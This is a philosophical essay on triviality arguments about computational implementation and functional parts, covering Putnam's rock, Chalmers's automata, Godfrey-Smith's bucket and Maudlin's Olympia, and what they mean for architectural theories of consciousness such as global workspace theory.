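# Triviality arguments about functional parts, and what they mean for theories of consciousness

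## What it means for a physical system to have functional parts

A triviality argument is an attempt to show that almost every physical object meets a condition proposed for singling out minds or computers. The best-known examples come from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued around 1990 that a rock or a wall carries out practically any computation if we can group its physical states however we like. The same freedom may cause trouble for the idea that a system has parts that do particular jobs, such as a memory or a mechanism of attention. Several theories of consciousness require such parts, arranged in a particular way. To judge whether those theories are in danger, we first need to know what a part is supposed to be and why anyone thought minds had to do with the arrangement of parts.

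### Mental states as causal roles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a thought, desire or pain is the kind of mental state it is because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. In the entry's deliberately crude example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire interferes. A certain kind of neural activity might play this role in humans, while something quite different might play it in a Martian with silicon insides, which would still be in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realization.

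Computational functionalism is a narrower view. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on assessing consciousness in AI systems, describes it as the thesis that the roles in question are specifically computational. A functionalist can reject this thesis, for instance by holding that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and survival instincts that go beyond processing data.

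Functionalists need facts about what goes on inside a system, unlike behaviorists, who tried to define mental states by dispositions to behave. Putnam objected to behaviorism by imagining "perfect actors", people who are in pain but have exactly the behavioral dispositions of people who are not. Whatever distinguishes the actors from people without pain has to lie in their internal states and in what those states cause.

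Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, shows what the resulting definitions look like, using a toy theory that he himself calls ridiculously simple. Pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. Replace the mental words with variables and the definition of pain becomes:

> *y* is in pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pin pricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes both *x*₂ and loud noises, *x*₂ causes brow wrinkling, and *y* is in *x*₁.

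The "there are states such that" form is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The method is attractive because no mental vocabulary remains on the right-hand side. The remaining claim is that some states or other stand in the listed relations, and the formula by itself doesn't limit what can count as a state. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists add that only one family of states in each individual should fit the definition.

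### Machines, states and mappings

The total state of a physical system, such as a brain, a rock or a vending machine, is its complete physical condition at a given moment. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that it carries out.

A finite-state automaton (FSA) is a simple abstract machine with a finite list of undivided states and rules for moving between them. Temple University's course notes *A Formal Definition of a Finite State Machine with Output* (2015) list six ingredients: a set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a function *f* that gives the next state for each state and input, a function *g* that gives the output for each state and input, and a starting state.

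A good example, from a Georgia Tech class handout, is a machine that sells a drink for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It needs only three states because it releases the drink as soon as the last coin goes in, so it never has to hold a credit of 15 cents. If we leave out the case where two coins arrive at once (the machine rejects them and stays in the same state), a small table describes the whole automaton.

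| Credit so far | No coin | 5-cent coin | 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | stay at 0 | go to 5 | go to 10 |
| 5 cents | stay at 5 | go to 10 | release drink, go to 0 |
| 10 cents | stay at 10 | release drink, go to 0 | reject coin, stay at 10 |

The bottom right cell reflects a quirk of this design, which rejects a second 10-cent coin instead of accepting it and giving change.

Nothing in the table mentions metal, springs or voltages. To connect it with an actual box in a hallway one needs a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states to the states of the abstract computation. Suppose the box holds 5 cents of credit on a cold morning, and again on a hot afternoon after somebody has scratched the door. Its total states on the two occasions differ in countless ways, and the mapping sends both of them to "5 cents". Call the mapping *m*. The box implements the automaton if, whenever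 it is in a physical state *p* and receives an input *i*, it goes into a physical state *p*′ for which

> *m*(*p*′) = *f*(*m*(*p*), *i*)

and produces the output *g*(*m*(*p*), *i*). In other words, if you translate the box's present state into the table and then follow the table, you arrive at the same place as if you let the box run and translated afterwards. (Physical inputs and outputs need a translation as well, since a coin is a piece of metal and "5-cent coin" is a column heading.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the basic idea, under the name of the simple mapping account, to papers that Putnam published in the 1960s.

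Grouping many physical states together is legitimate and unavoidable, because an object has uncountably many states under ordinary physical descriptions and the table lists only three. The important question is which groupings are allowed. Putnam later argued that if there are no limits on them, every ordinary open system implements every FSA.

The states of an FSA also have no internal structure. The vending machine is at 5 cents or at 10, and the description includes nothing else about its state. This makes an FSA awkward for describing a person, since someone who has a headache, wants lunch and remembers a telephone number would be in a single state, with no component that was the headache. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists today prefer Ramsey-style definitions to machine tables.

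*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996), a reply to Putnam, still uses automata but gives their states structure. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, is an abstract machine whose state is a list of components, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *Sⁿ*], each with finitely many possible values. Each component has its own rule for determining its next value from the input and the previous values of the components, though often only a few of those values matter.

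The vending machine works as an example here too, because the version in the Georgia Tech handout stores the credit in two registers, *A* and *B*, which each hold 0 or 1. *A* is 1 when the credit is 10 cents, *B* is 1 when the credit is 5 cents, and both are 0 when there is no credit. They are never both 1. *B*'s next value is 1 if both registers were at 0 and a 5-cent coin arrives, or if *B* was already at 1 and no coin arrives. *A*'s next value is 1 if both were at 0 and a 10-cent coin arrives, if *B* was at 1 and a 5-cent coin arrives, or if *A* was already at 1 and the customer does anything other than insert a 5-cent coin. Together the two rules reproduce every change of credit in the table, but with two registers that change and affect each other instead of the FSA's single state.

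### Three senses of "part"

Whether *A* and *B* are parts of the vending machine depends on which of three meanings of "part" one has in mind, and people who argue about this topic can easily confuse them.

A part may be a piece of matter. In this sense, the top half of the vending machine is a part of it, and so is the object that consists of its left side panel and one coin in the till. There are endlessly many such parts, but their number is harmless. A brick has a left half even if nobody ever cuts it, but this means only that some of the brick is on the left, and no theory of mind draws any conclusion from that.

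A part may also be a variable in a description. A variable assigns a value to each total state of the system, which sorts the total states into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one group. A *division into parts* consists of several such variables, each treated as the state of one part. Chalmers describes decompositions this way, as sets of parameters over a system's states, when he considers what remains of the idea without any further requirements.

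We can easily define variables that no single part of a machine holds. For example, we can keep *A* but replace *B* with *C*, which is 1 whenever the machine holds any credit. At 0 cents *A* and *C* are both 0, at 5 cents only *C* is 1, and at 10 cents both are 1. This pair distinguishes the machine's three states as well as *A* and *B* do, and we can write a rule for the next value of *C* from *A*, *C* and the coin. But neither register holds *C*, so anyone who wants to know its value has to look at both.

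Lastly, a part may be a functional part, which is defined by what it does in the system, regardless of its material. Block takes his examples from cars. Anything that lifts the valves in an engine with a certain organization is a valve-lifter, whereas a camshaft is one particular kind of device for lifting them. He also describes a style of explanation that uses functional parts. For example, one can explain how a factory produces refrigerators by citing the capacities of its assembly lines, workers and machines, and how these fit together. He notes that the same explanation could hold for a factory with half as many assembly lines, each doing double duty. So a functional part doesn't need its own piece of machinery.

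People disagree about functional parts. Saying that a system has one is a claim about how the system works, and it should be possible for such a claim to be wrong. A credit detector, for example, would be a part whose job is to register whether there is any money in the vending machine. The variable *C* behaves as the state of a credit detector should. If having such a variable is sufficient, then the machine has a credit detector, along with a great many other parts that no engineer put there. If it isn't sufficient, we need an account of what else is required. One requirement could be a separate register, which *A* and *B* have and *C* lacks. That is a natural requirement for a vending machine, but a brain does not come with a circuit diagram, and the factory with its double-duty lines gives us reason not to expect one location for each job.

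### Theories of consciousness that require parts

This matters little for a vending machine, but it becomes serious for an *architectural criterion*, a condition for consciousness that requires certain parts arranged in a certain way.

The standard example is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed. In the version described in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a mind contains *modules*, specialized processes that work largely independently and in parallel. Dehaene and colleagues named five main ones in humans, for perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control. Information from the modules competes for a place in the *workspace*, a store of limited capacity. Whatever enters the workspace is broadcast to the modules, which can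 all use it. On this theory, a representation is conscious when it is in the workspace. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) likens the workspace to a central clearing-house.

Binocular rivalry is one piece of evidence for the limited capacity. When experimenters show a different image to each eye, the subject sees the two images alternately, rather than a blend or both together, as one would expect if the images were competing for a single place.

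How the parts are arranged matters as much as which parts there are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast the workspace design with a pairwise one, in which modules communicate directly with one another without pooling information. A system could have all the modules and still fail the criterion because it lacks a workspace.

All of these parts are functional parts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Baars and his co-authors deny that any one brain region is the workspace and look instead for a "functional hub" that can draw on many regions. A designer also can't make a component a workspace by labeling it "workspace". *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), a paper on how to test for workspace computation in language models, describes a model with a purpose-built workspace that made almost no use of the workspace's broadcast after training.

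Applying an architectural criterion requires knowing which functional parts a system has. A case from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini shows that whether a system counts as conscious can depend on those parts. They consider software characters that live in a simulated town. Each character uses a language model for its thinking and keeps its perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans together in one long text file. They judge that if global workspace theory is correct, these characters are probably not conscious, partly because it is unclear whether the characters contain a set of parallel modules at all. They then sketch a new design that uses the same language model but has separate modules for perception, for belief, and for desires and plans, whose contents compete for entry to a central workspace. They conclude that a character built that way would be conscious, again assuming the theory is correct.

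But the original text file already held perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans. Someone could sort its entries by kind, treat each group as a variable, and claim that the modules were there all along. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a group of entries does no processing of its own. That seems right, but it assumes that one can already tell which processing belongs to which part, which is what the person making the claim disputes.

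Borderline cases would not do the theory much harm, since most scientific terms have them. It would be much worse if we could divide the same system in two ways, one with a workspace among its parts and one without, and nothing about the system favored either division. The theory would then imply both that the system is conscious and that it isn't, or it would imply neither. Chalmers says that a distinction between natural and unnatural physical states has to be objective "if having a mind is to be an objective matter". The same holds for functional parts if consciousness depends on them. So the question is whether there is a fact about which functional parts a physical system has, beyond the many ways someone could sort its total states into variables.

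## Putnam's and Searle's arguments and the counterfactual reply

The worry that functionalism attributes minds to too many things goes back at least to 1978, when Ian Hinckfuss raised an example at a conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy. He pointed out that a great deal goes on inside a pail of water, and that some of it might by chance briefly match the functional organization of a human being. A functionalist would then apparently have to say that the pail had a mind until the match ended.

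Hinckfuss relied on a lucky accident, but Searle thought none was needed. In a 1992 passage quoted in Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Searle claims that the wall behind him is implementing WordStar, a word processor of the period, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He held that the same is true of any program and any sufficiently complex object. On this view, the physics of the wall doesn't settle which program it runs, because that depends on how somebody chooses to describe the wall. If that is right, the claim that the brain runs a particular program is not a discovery about the brain.

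Searle didn't explain how to find the pattern. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who rejects the conclusion, worked out what it would take. Someone would first run WordStar on a real computer and record the contents of every register at every step. They would then choose some parts of the wall and pair the state of those parts in each successive time interval with the register contents at the corresponding step. The finished list would translate the wall's states into a WordStar session. Copeland objects that the real computer did all the computing and that the list covers only the recorded session. The most important objection is that the list gives no information about what the wall would have done if the typist had pressed a different key.

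### Putnam's proof

Putnam gave a proof rather than an example like Searle's. At the back of his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argues that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every FSA. He begins with automata that have no inputs or outputs, so each state has a fixed successor.

The proof rests on the physical assumption that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam argues that every such object is exposed to radiation from some natural clock, which leaves a trace on it. Chalmers suspects there could be exceptions, since signals from several sources might cancel out. He grants the assumption anyway, because the proof would be alarming enough even if it covered only objects whose total states never repeat.

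Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, *A* and *B*. Over seven steps, the automaton goes through the sequence *ABABABA*. Putnam shows that the rock does too, as follows.

1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals of one minute each.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through during the first minute and call the collection *s*₁. Do the same for the other minutes, which gives *s*₂ to *s*₇. Because the rock never repeats a total state, no total state belongs to two collections.
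3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Map *a* to *A* and *b* to *B*.

From 12:00 to 12:07 the rock goes through *abababa*, which the mapping translates into *ABABABA*.

One might complain that *a* and *b* are not real states because their definition mentions clock times. Chalmers regards this as a misreading. The times only serve to pick out the total states, and once we have picked them out, *a* is a fixed collection of physical conditions. (Compare "the temperatures in Paris last week", which picks out a fixed set of numbers that could turn up again in Oslo.)

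The procedure we used for the alternating automaton works for any other automaton without inputs, however complicated, provided we have enough intervals. Suppose we want the rock to be a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. We define red as *s*₁ or *s*₄ or *s*₇, green as *s*₂ or *s*₅, and amber as *s*₃ or *s*₆. The rock goes through the same total states during the same seven minutes, and we have only grouped them differently.

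Putnam also wanted the rock's being in *a* to *cause* its transition to *b*, since requiring only that one state follow the other seems too weak. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows the laws of nature, knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment, and knows the conditions at the rock's boundary from then on. This being could work out that the rock would be in *b* a minute later.

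### Why one run is not enough

Chalmers objects that the omniscient being gets too much information. Anyone who knows everything that will act on the rock during the next minute can work out its state during that minute. An implementation requires that state *a* itself, together with the laws of nature, lead to *b*. A gust of wind at 12:01 could have pushed the rock into some total state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*, and Putnam's construction doesn't rule this out.

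The argument about the rock doesn't establish what Chalmers calls a strong conditional, a claim that a system would move from one state to another however it came to be in the first. It establishes only the much weaker claim that whenever the rock was in *a* between 12:00 and 12:07, it went on to *b*. That claim is true, but it only describes what happened, and a law of nature has to do more. For example, if two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some unusual circumstance, that would not be the law of gravity.

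An even more serious gap concerns transitions that never happen at all. Suppose the automaton's table also contains the rules that *C* leads to *D* and *D* leads to *E*, and the run in question happens to visit only *A* and *B*. Putnam's recipe then assigns no physical state to *C*. We could pick some total states that the rock never enters and declare them to be *C*, but we would have no reason to think that the rock would go from there into *D*. (On the weaker reading of the conditional the rule would be true for a silly reason. Every occasion on which the rock was in *C* was followed by *D*, because there were no such occasions.)

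So Putnam has shown only that the rock matches a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states it passes through on one run. A vending machine that has never been fed a 10-cent coin would still respond to one in a certain way, and that response is part of what we mean by calling it that machine. Chalmers therefore tightens the definition of implementation to require that the mapping cover every formal state and that a strong conditional hold for every transition in the table, whether or not it ever occurs.

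Putnam had anticipated a demand for counterfactuals, and he answered that they are too vague to rely on. On the philosopher David Lewis's well-known theory, whether *b* would have occurred without *a* depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and it is unclear which worlds those are. Scheutz likewise objects that counterfactuals bring a debate about their legitimacy into a theory of implementation, where it doesn't belong. But strong conditionals don't depend on similarity between worlds. They cover all situations in which the system is in *a*, or perhaps all but a few freakish ones, however different from the actual situation. This seems a good answer to Putnam, and anyone who finds it too vague will have trouble with ordinary scientific laws as well.

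### A clock and a dial

Chalmers goes on to repair Putnam's argument himself, and the repairs are simple, so functionalists still have reason to worry despite the counterfactual reply.

The system should contain a clock to make the transitions reliable. A clock is a part that goes through a sequence of distinct states whatever happens around it. The system should also contain a dial to provide states for the transitions that never occur. A dial is a part that has as many positions as we like and stays wherever someone sets it. Both are easy to find. Radioactive decay might serve as a clock, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

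In one example, an automaton has four states. *A* and *B* alternate, and so do *C* and *D*. On the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the automaton starts in *A*. The table shows which formal state we assign to each combination of clock and dial.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | *A* | *B* | *A* | *B* |
| Dial at 2 | *C* | *D* | *C* | *D* |

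The system never visits the bottom row, because nobody moves the dial. But if it were in *C*, it would go into *D*. The system is in *C* when the dial is at 2 and the clock is at 1 or 3, and the next tick then takes it to *D*, however the dial got to 2. An automaton with more unvisited states needs more rows. The entries at the right-hand edge of the table also need successors, which a clock that never runs out of states provides. So every system with a suitable clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even if implementation requires the strong conditionals to hold.

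Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds. Each of their states has exactly one successor, so their states form a few unbranching lines that end in loops, and a system with a clock and a dial can implement that structure. What a person does next, by contrast, depends on what happens to them. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person without any of the person's ability to respond to other events.

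That is reasonable for inputless automata, but the repair shows that strong conditionals alone don't block arbitrary groupings. The collection of clock readings *C* is as arbitrary as Putnam's state *a*. Copeland required that an acceptable match get the counterfactuals right and not be constructed after the fact. Scheutz argues that a construction like Putnam's can meet both conditions.

### An input memory, and the slide into behaviorism

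Putnam conceded that his result is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. We can group a rock's internal states as we please, but we can't declare that a coin went in or that a drink came out. So for these automata he claimed only that any physical system with the right inputs and outputs also has the right internal states.

His original recipe doesn't establish this either, because it labels the system's successive states to suit the inputs that actually arrive and leaves open what would have happened with other inputs. A clock doesn't help, since it ticks on in the same way whatever the input. A new problem can also arise if two different histories lead to the same physical state but would leave the automaton in different formal states, because the mapping would then have to send one physical state to two formal ones.

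Chalmers shows that an *input memory* removes the obstacle. An input memory is any part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. Suppose that a box releases drinks exactly when our vending machine would, and also keeps a list of the coins it has received. We map the empty list to "0 cents" and every other list to the state the vending machine would be in after those coins. So "5, 5" and "10" both map to "10 cents", while "5, 10" maps to "0 cents", because the machine has just released a drink. When another coin is added, the longer list maps to the right state because we defined the mapping that way. This works for all lists, including the ones that never occur. If the automaton has states that no list reaches, a second position of the dial can provide them, as before. All the strong conditionals hold, so any system with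 an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose input-output behavior it shares.

This hardly matters for a vending machine, but it matters more for two automata that Chalmers describes. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other takes a number, calculates exhaustively whether it is prime, and then outputs zero either way. They behave identically, though intuitively only the second tests numbers for primality. Yet a device that does nothing but output zeros also implements the prime tester once we add a dial and a list of inputs. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it.

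This result is worse than counterintuitive for functionalism about the mind. Putnam's perfect actors were supposed to show that behavior doesn't settle what someone feels. Suppose an actor who is in pain has a dial and a video camera that records all inputs. The actor then implements the automaton of a person who behaves the same way without being in pain, and that person, with the same equipment, implements the actor's automaton. If having a certain automaton were enough for having a certain mind, the two would have to be mentally alike. Functionalism would then differ from behaviorism only over people who don't carry cameras and dials, which is not a difference worth defending. The same goes for a giant lookup table, which stores an output for every possible series of inputs. Whether a *finite* table would qualify depends on whether we accept that it has no entries after a certain time,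 but human lives are finite too.

Chalmers gives another argument for the same conclusion, this time without a memory or dial. A standard theorem in computation theory implies that any two FSAs with the same input-output behavior implement a common simpler one. (For the prime tester and the zero machine, this can have a single state, in which it always outputs zero.) Suppose that when a simple automaton is enough to produce a system's behavior, any extra structure is an implementation detail that makes no mental difference. This principle is appealing because we don't think the brand of a computer's chips matters to the program. But it implies that the mental lives of two systems that behave alike depend on the same simple automaton, so again only behavior counts. Either the principle is false or FSAs are the wrong basis for a theory of mind.

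One might object that the list of coins shouldn't count, because it has no effect on what the box does. Chalmers leaves this objection open, but he points out that the prime tester's calculations make no difference to its output either, and we wanted to count those. His own solution is to replace FSAs with CSAs, whose states have components that vary separately.

### The bucket that sells drinks

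Even after these repairs, we can deny that a rock has a mind simply because it doesn't behave like a person. Peter Godfrey-Smith challenged this reassurance in 2009. In his summary in *Online Papers*, he argues that functional descriptions of the usual kind either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behavior.

His example is a bucket of water that becomes a vending machine. The original passage, which Schiller quotes at length in *The Swapping Constraint*, relies on what Godfrey-Smith calls the transducer layer. This is the part of a system that connects it with its environment, such as the human retina. Unlike ours, the vending machine in this example gives 5 cents back to a customer who puts in 20 cents.

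Customers drop 5-cent and 10-cent coins into the water. Each coin puts the water into a total state it has never been in before, and the ripples disturb the air above it in a unique way. Since different coins leave the water in different states, the water works as an input memory. But it can't dispense drinks, so a designer with enormous knowledge of the water's physical dispositions builds a device that detects the disturbances in the air. The device does nothing for some disturbances, releases a drink for others, and releases a drink with change for the rest.

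In a run of three coins, there are two possible histories after the first coin, four after the second and eight after the third. Together with the starting state, these give 15 states of the water. Six of them count as "empty", four as "5 cents" and five as "10 cents". These groups satisfy the machine's transition table for any sequence of up to three coins.

The water holds the record of past coins. The output device reacts only to the current disturbance, so it couldn't give the right answer unless the water responded differently to a 5-cent coin depending on what had gone in earlier. The device still does part of the computation. It must contain a separate entry for each of the 14 disturbances, and for a run of up to 20 coins it would need about two million entries, whereas a real vending machine needs only a table of six rules, however many customers come.

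The example troubles functionalists because most of us think transducers can be replaced without changing the mind. A woman with artificial retinas, for instance, has the same mind as before. Godfrey-Smith maintains that we can connect a bucket of water to the world through transducers so that it behaves like an intelligent agent. If so, it seems odd to credit the mind to the transducers. But if they don't supply the mind, the water already had whatever inner organization a mind requires, and so does the water in any other bucket. He concludes that functionalists need to restrict which total states can be grouped together.

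### Whether swapping excludes the bucket

Schiller proposes such a restriction. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if each maps to it in the usual way and we could swap them in the system without changing the structure of its possible future behavior or adjusting the transducer layer. The idea comes from computer hardware, where you can replace a logic gate with one that is similar enough and the computer will still run.

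After taking a 5-cent and a 10-cent coin, a real vending machine has released a drink and is back at zero. After three 5-cent coins it is also back at zero, though its total state is slightly different because the till holds different coins. If we could exchange these two conditions, the next customer would notice nothing. Schiller holds that the bucket is different. The water counts as "10 cents" both after one 10-cent coin and after two 5-cent coins, but if we exchanged these two states, the next coin would produce different ripples than it would have without the exchange. The designer would have to build a new output device to make the bucket behave like a vending machine again, so the two states were not the same computational state.

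This idea doesn't seem to work. Suppose the customer has dropped in only one 10-cent coin, but we put the water into the exact total state that follows two 5-cent coins. The water's dispositions depend on its total state, so the next coin will produce the same ripples as it would have after two 5-cent coins. The designer's device already has an entry for those ripples, because they belong to a possible history that it had to cover, and the entry is correct for "10 cents". So the customer gets the right drink and the right change from the *old* device.

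The ripples might depend on something besides the state of the water and the coin, such as a draft in the room at that moment. If so, it was never true that the water would respond suitably however it got into that state. The bucket then fails Chalmers's requirement of strong conditionals, and we don't need a new constraint to exclude it. The only other problem is that at the end of the run the device may run out of entries for the state we moved. A designer can postpone this by covering twice as many coins as the customers will use.

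Schiller anticipates the objection that states which map to the same computational state will pass the swapping test automatically. He answers that the physical outputs change after a swap, and that only an arbitrary grouping makes different ripples count as the same output. That is true, but a real vending machine never releases two cans in exactly the same way either, since one lands slightly to the left of the other. We ignore this difference because we have already decided to count all can releases as the same output. In a footnote, Schiller suggests that a genuine computer's initial mapping fixes how finely we describe its behavior, and that swapping changes nothing at that level of detail. If the bucket's initial mapping can do the same, all the ripples that lead to a drink are one output, and swapping changes nothing there either. If we instead describe both systems in full physical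 detail, both fail the test.

So the swapping test rules out the bucket only after we have decided which outputs belong together. Someone could defend that decision by pointing out that can releases resemble one another physically, while the drink-releasing ripples have little in common apart from their entries in the designer's catalog. I think Schiller's examples depend on this difference, and he says the constraint can be viewed as a way to spell out a naturalness condition. But then we need an account of physical resemblance before we can apply the test.

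Even if that can be settled, the constraint faces another problem. A brain state from someone's youth may not fit into the same person's brain forty years later, just as a dry piece may not fit into a waterlogged jigsaw puzzle. The same problem arises when a brain reorganizes itself after a stroke. Schiller answers that the reorganized brain is a new physical system, which may run the same computation again. This answer preserves the constraint, but it means that nothing in the constraint makes the old state and the new one the same.

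### Can unused transitions matter to experience?

So far the counterfactual reply has looked too weak, since it needs help from some restriction on groupings. An older worry is that counterfactuals are irrelevant to consciousness. Consciousness happens at particular times, so it is unclear why a toothache at 12:05 should depend on what the system would have done if something else had happened.

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) turned this into an argument that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. He assumes that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity that supports the experience during that period. So placing an inert object next to a system, without any interaction between them, cannot change the system's experience or give it one if it had none. A computational theory adds that running a certain program on a certain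 input is sufficient for, say, a toothache, and that nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.

Maudlin then describes a machine, Olympia, that poses a problem for this combination. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* uses the name Klara for an ordinary machine that runs the toothache program. On one input, Olympia goes through the same states as Klara, but in a mindlessly simple way. According to *Conscious Computations*, the hardware consists of tanks, pipes and a hose. The hose moves along the row of tanks, filling empty ones and knocking the stoppers out of full ones. With any other input, Olympia would go wrong, so a computationalist will say that she isn't computing and has no toothache.

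Maudlin then places a complete Klara next to each step of Olympia, ready to take over if the input differs from the expected one. As *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains, this restores Olympia's ability to respond correctly to other inputs, and so presumably her consciousness. But when the expected input arrives, the Klaras never move, so their presence alone would make the difference between a machine with a toothache and a machine without one. Anyone who finds this absurd must give up one of the three assumptions, and Maudlin gives up the computational theory.

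Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion by removing things instead of adding them. He first observes that fixing a machine's input removes its branches. His example, borrowed from Alan Turing, is a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless someone applies the brake. If we know that the brake stays off, each position can lead to only one other, and the wheel repeats the same cycle like a clock.

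Bishop next asks us to imagine a robot that is conscious because it runs the right program. Throughout the experiment, it looks at a red square and reports the color. We then delete, one at a time, the branches of the program that the robot doesn't take. Every robot in the resulting series goes through the same states and gives the same reports. The last one can follow only a single fixed sequence of states, which Putnam's method can find in any open physical system. If the first robot vividly experiences red and the last one doesn't, then at some point the experience must have faded or vanished because we deleted instructions that the robot was never going to execute. Bishop finds this implausible. He infers that the last robot sees red just as the first does, and that functionalism therefore implies that experience exists throughout the physical world.

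Someone might answer that the last robot has lost its sensitivity to the world. Bishop replies by imagining that the cable between the first robot's camera and its image memory comes loose, while the memory goes on holding a picture of a red square. The robot is now blind to its surroundings, but its program reads the same numbers and runs exactly as before. It would be strange if the loose cable changed the experience.

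Chalmers acknowledged in 1996 that Maudlin's argument needed a separate treatment. He later replied to Bishop that the deletions plausibly destroy the system's beliefs, because a system with a belief is disposed to reason and act in many different ways depending on what comes up, and the deletions gradually remove those dispositions. Bishop modeled his series on an argument by Chalmers in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with functionally equivalent parts. That argument relies on the subject's beliefs staying the same throughout, which makes it hard to accept that the subject's experience fades unnoticed. Nothing guarantees that beliefs stay the same in Bishop's series. As for the broken cable, a blind person has lost sensitivity to light, but the processes inside that person's head could still have gone differently in many ways, while those in the last robot could not.

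The blindness reply seems right to me, and it resolves the cable case, but it doesn't solve the original puzzle of how a mere capacity could affect how something feels *now*. Chalmers doesn't really explain this. He says we don't understand how any physical property gives rise to experience, so it isn't especially mysterious if some of the relevant properties are dispositions.

A functionalist can add that a robot with an extra branch in its program differs in its present structure from a robot without it, even though an event that never occurs has no influence on anything. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, an abstract for a talk against Bishop, presents his argument as a charge that computationalists cannot be physicalists, because they make experience depend on nonphysical differences. That charge fails if the dispositions rest on the present arrangement of the hardware.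 The same reply applies to Olympia, whose attached Klaras are physically there. A functionalist does have to reject Maudlin's stronger assumption that only *activity* counts and that idle structure can never make a difference.

I don't find that assumption obvious, though it is appealing. Someone who keeps it can't use strong conditionals to explain why a person feels pain and a wall doesn't, because the wall's molecules go through a matching series of states. Dropping the assumption allows that explanation, but it also means accepting that two systems can do exactly the same things for five minutes while only one is conscious.

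## How the argument extends from states to parts

Chalmers hoped that CSAs would escape Putnam's argument because their states are lists of components. To implement one, a rock would have to contain several things that affect one another in the right way, and few rocks do. But a component is a variable, and a variable is just another way of grouping total states. Anyone who may group states freely may therefore make up components freely too. The argument about parts has three premises:

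1. A system has certain functional parts if we can sort its total states into variables, one for each part, that change according to the right rules.
2. We can sort the total states of almost any system into variables in many ways, and the variables in different sortings often follow different rules.
3. Nothing about the system itself makes one of these sortings the correct one.

So which functional parts a system has depends on a choice of sorting as well as on the system itself.

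The first premise relies on functionalists' own definitions, which require only that some states or other play the listed roles. The second premise is a mathematical claim that is true in a weak form and false in a strong one. Opponents of the argument mostly attack the third premise or add a requirement to the first that only some sortings meet.

### The collapse of CSAs into FSAs

Chalmers himself shows what happens if a component may be any grouping of total states. Take a CSA, write down every combination of values that its components can have, and treat each combination as one undivided state with the same successors as before. The result is an FSA that matches the CSA step for step. Now suppose that a physical system implements this FSA under a mapping *m*. We can find the CSA's components in the same system with one definition:

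> component *i* has value *j* in total state *p* if and only if the *i*th entry of the combination *m*(*p*) is *j*

This gives each component exactly one value in every total state that *m* covers, so each component is a proper variable. Each component also changes as the CSA requires, because when the system goes from *p* to *p*′, *m*(*p*′) is the combination that the CSA prescribes after *m*(*p*). Implementing the CSA is therefore no harder than implementing the matching FSA.

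We can also say that the box that implemented the vending machine by keeping a list of coins has the machine's two registers. *A* is 1 whenever the list maps to 10 cents, and *B* is 1 whenever it maps to 5 cents. Nobody could remove *A* and leave *B* in place, since both are facts about the same list. Yet *A* and *B* satisfy the rules for the two registers, whatever coins arrive.

Chalmers concludes that the components must be independent in some strong sense, and he suggests requiring each to occupy its own region of the system. Without such a condition, a CSA is no harder for a physical system to implement than an FSA, so the triviality arguments about FSAs apply to CSAs too.

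### A wheel with two sets of parts

The box needed a list of coins to imitate a machine that somebody had already designed. A simpler device, with no such list, shows that one system can be divided into parts in different ways. Imagine a wheel with a pointer that moves from north to east, south, west and back to north, one step per tick. It has four states, the same number as two parts that can each be 0 or 1. Here are two ways to label them.

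| Pointer | First labelling | Second labelling |
|---|---|---|
| North | 00 | 00 |
| East | 01 | 01 |
| South | 10 | 11 |
| West | 11 | 10 |

The first labelling counts in binary. The second bit flips at every tick, whatever the first bit is. The first bit flips only if the second bit was 1. So the second part affects the first, but the first doesn't affect the second.

In the second labelling, the first bit takes the second bit's previous value, and the second bit takes the opposite of the first bit's previous value. Each part's next value depends only on the other part, so the two form a loop.

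Both descriptions get all four transitions right. If someone turns the pointer to south by hand, the first set of rules takes 10 to 11 and the second takes 11 to 10, and both results mean west. So the strong conditionals that excluded Putnam's original construction don't favor either division.

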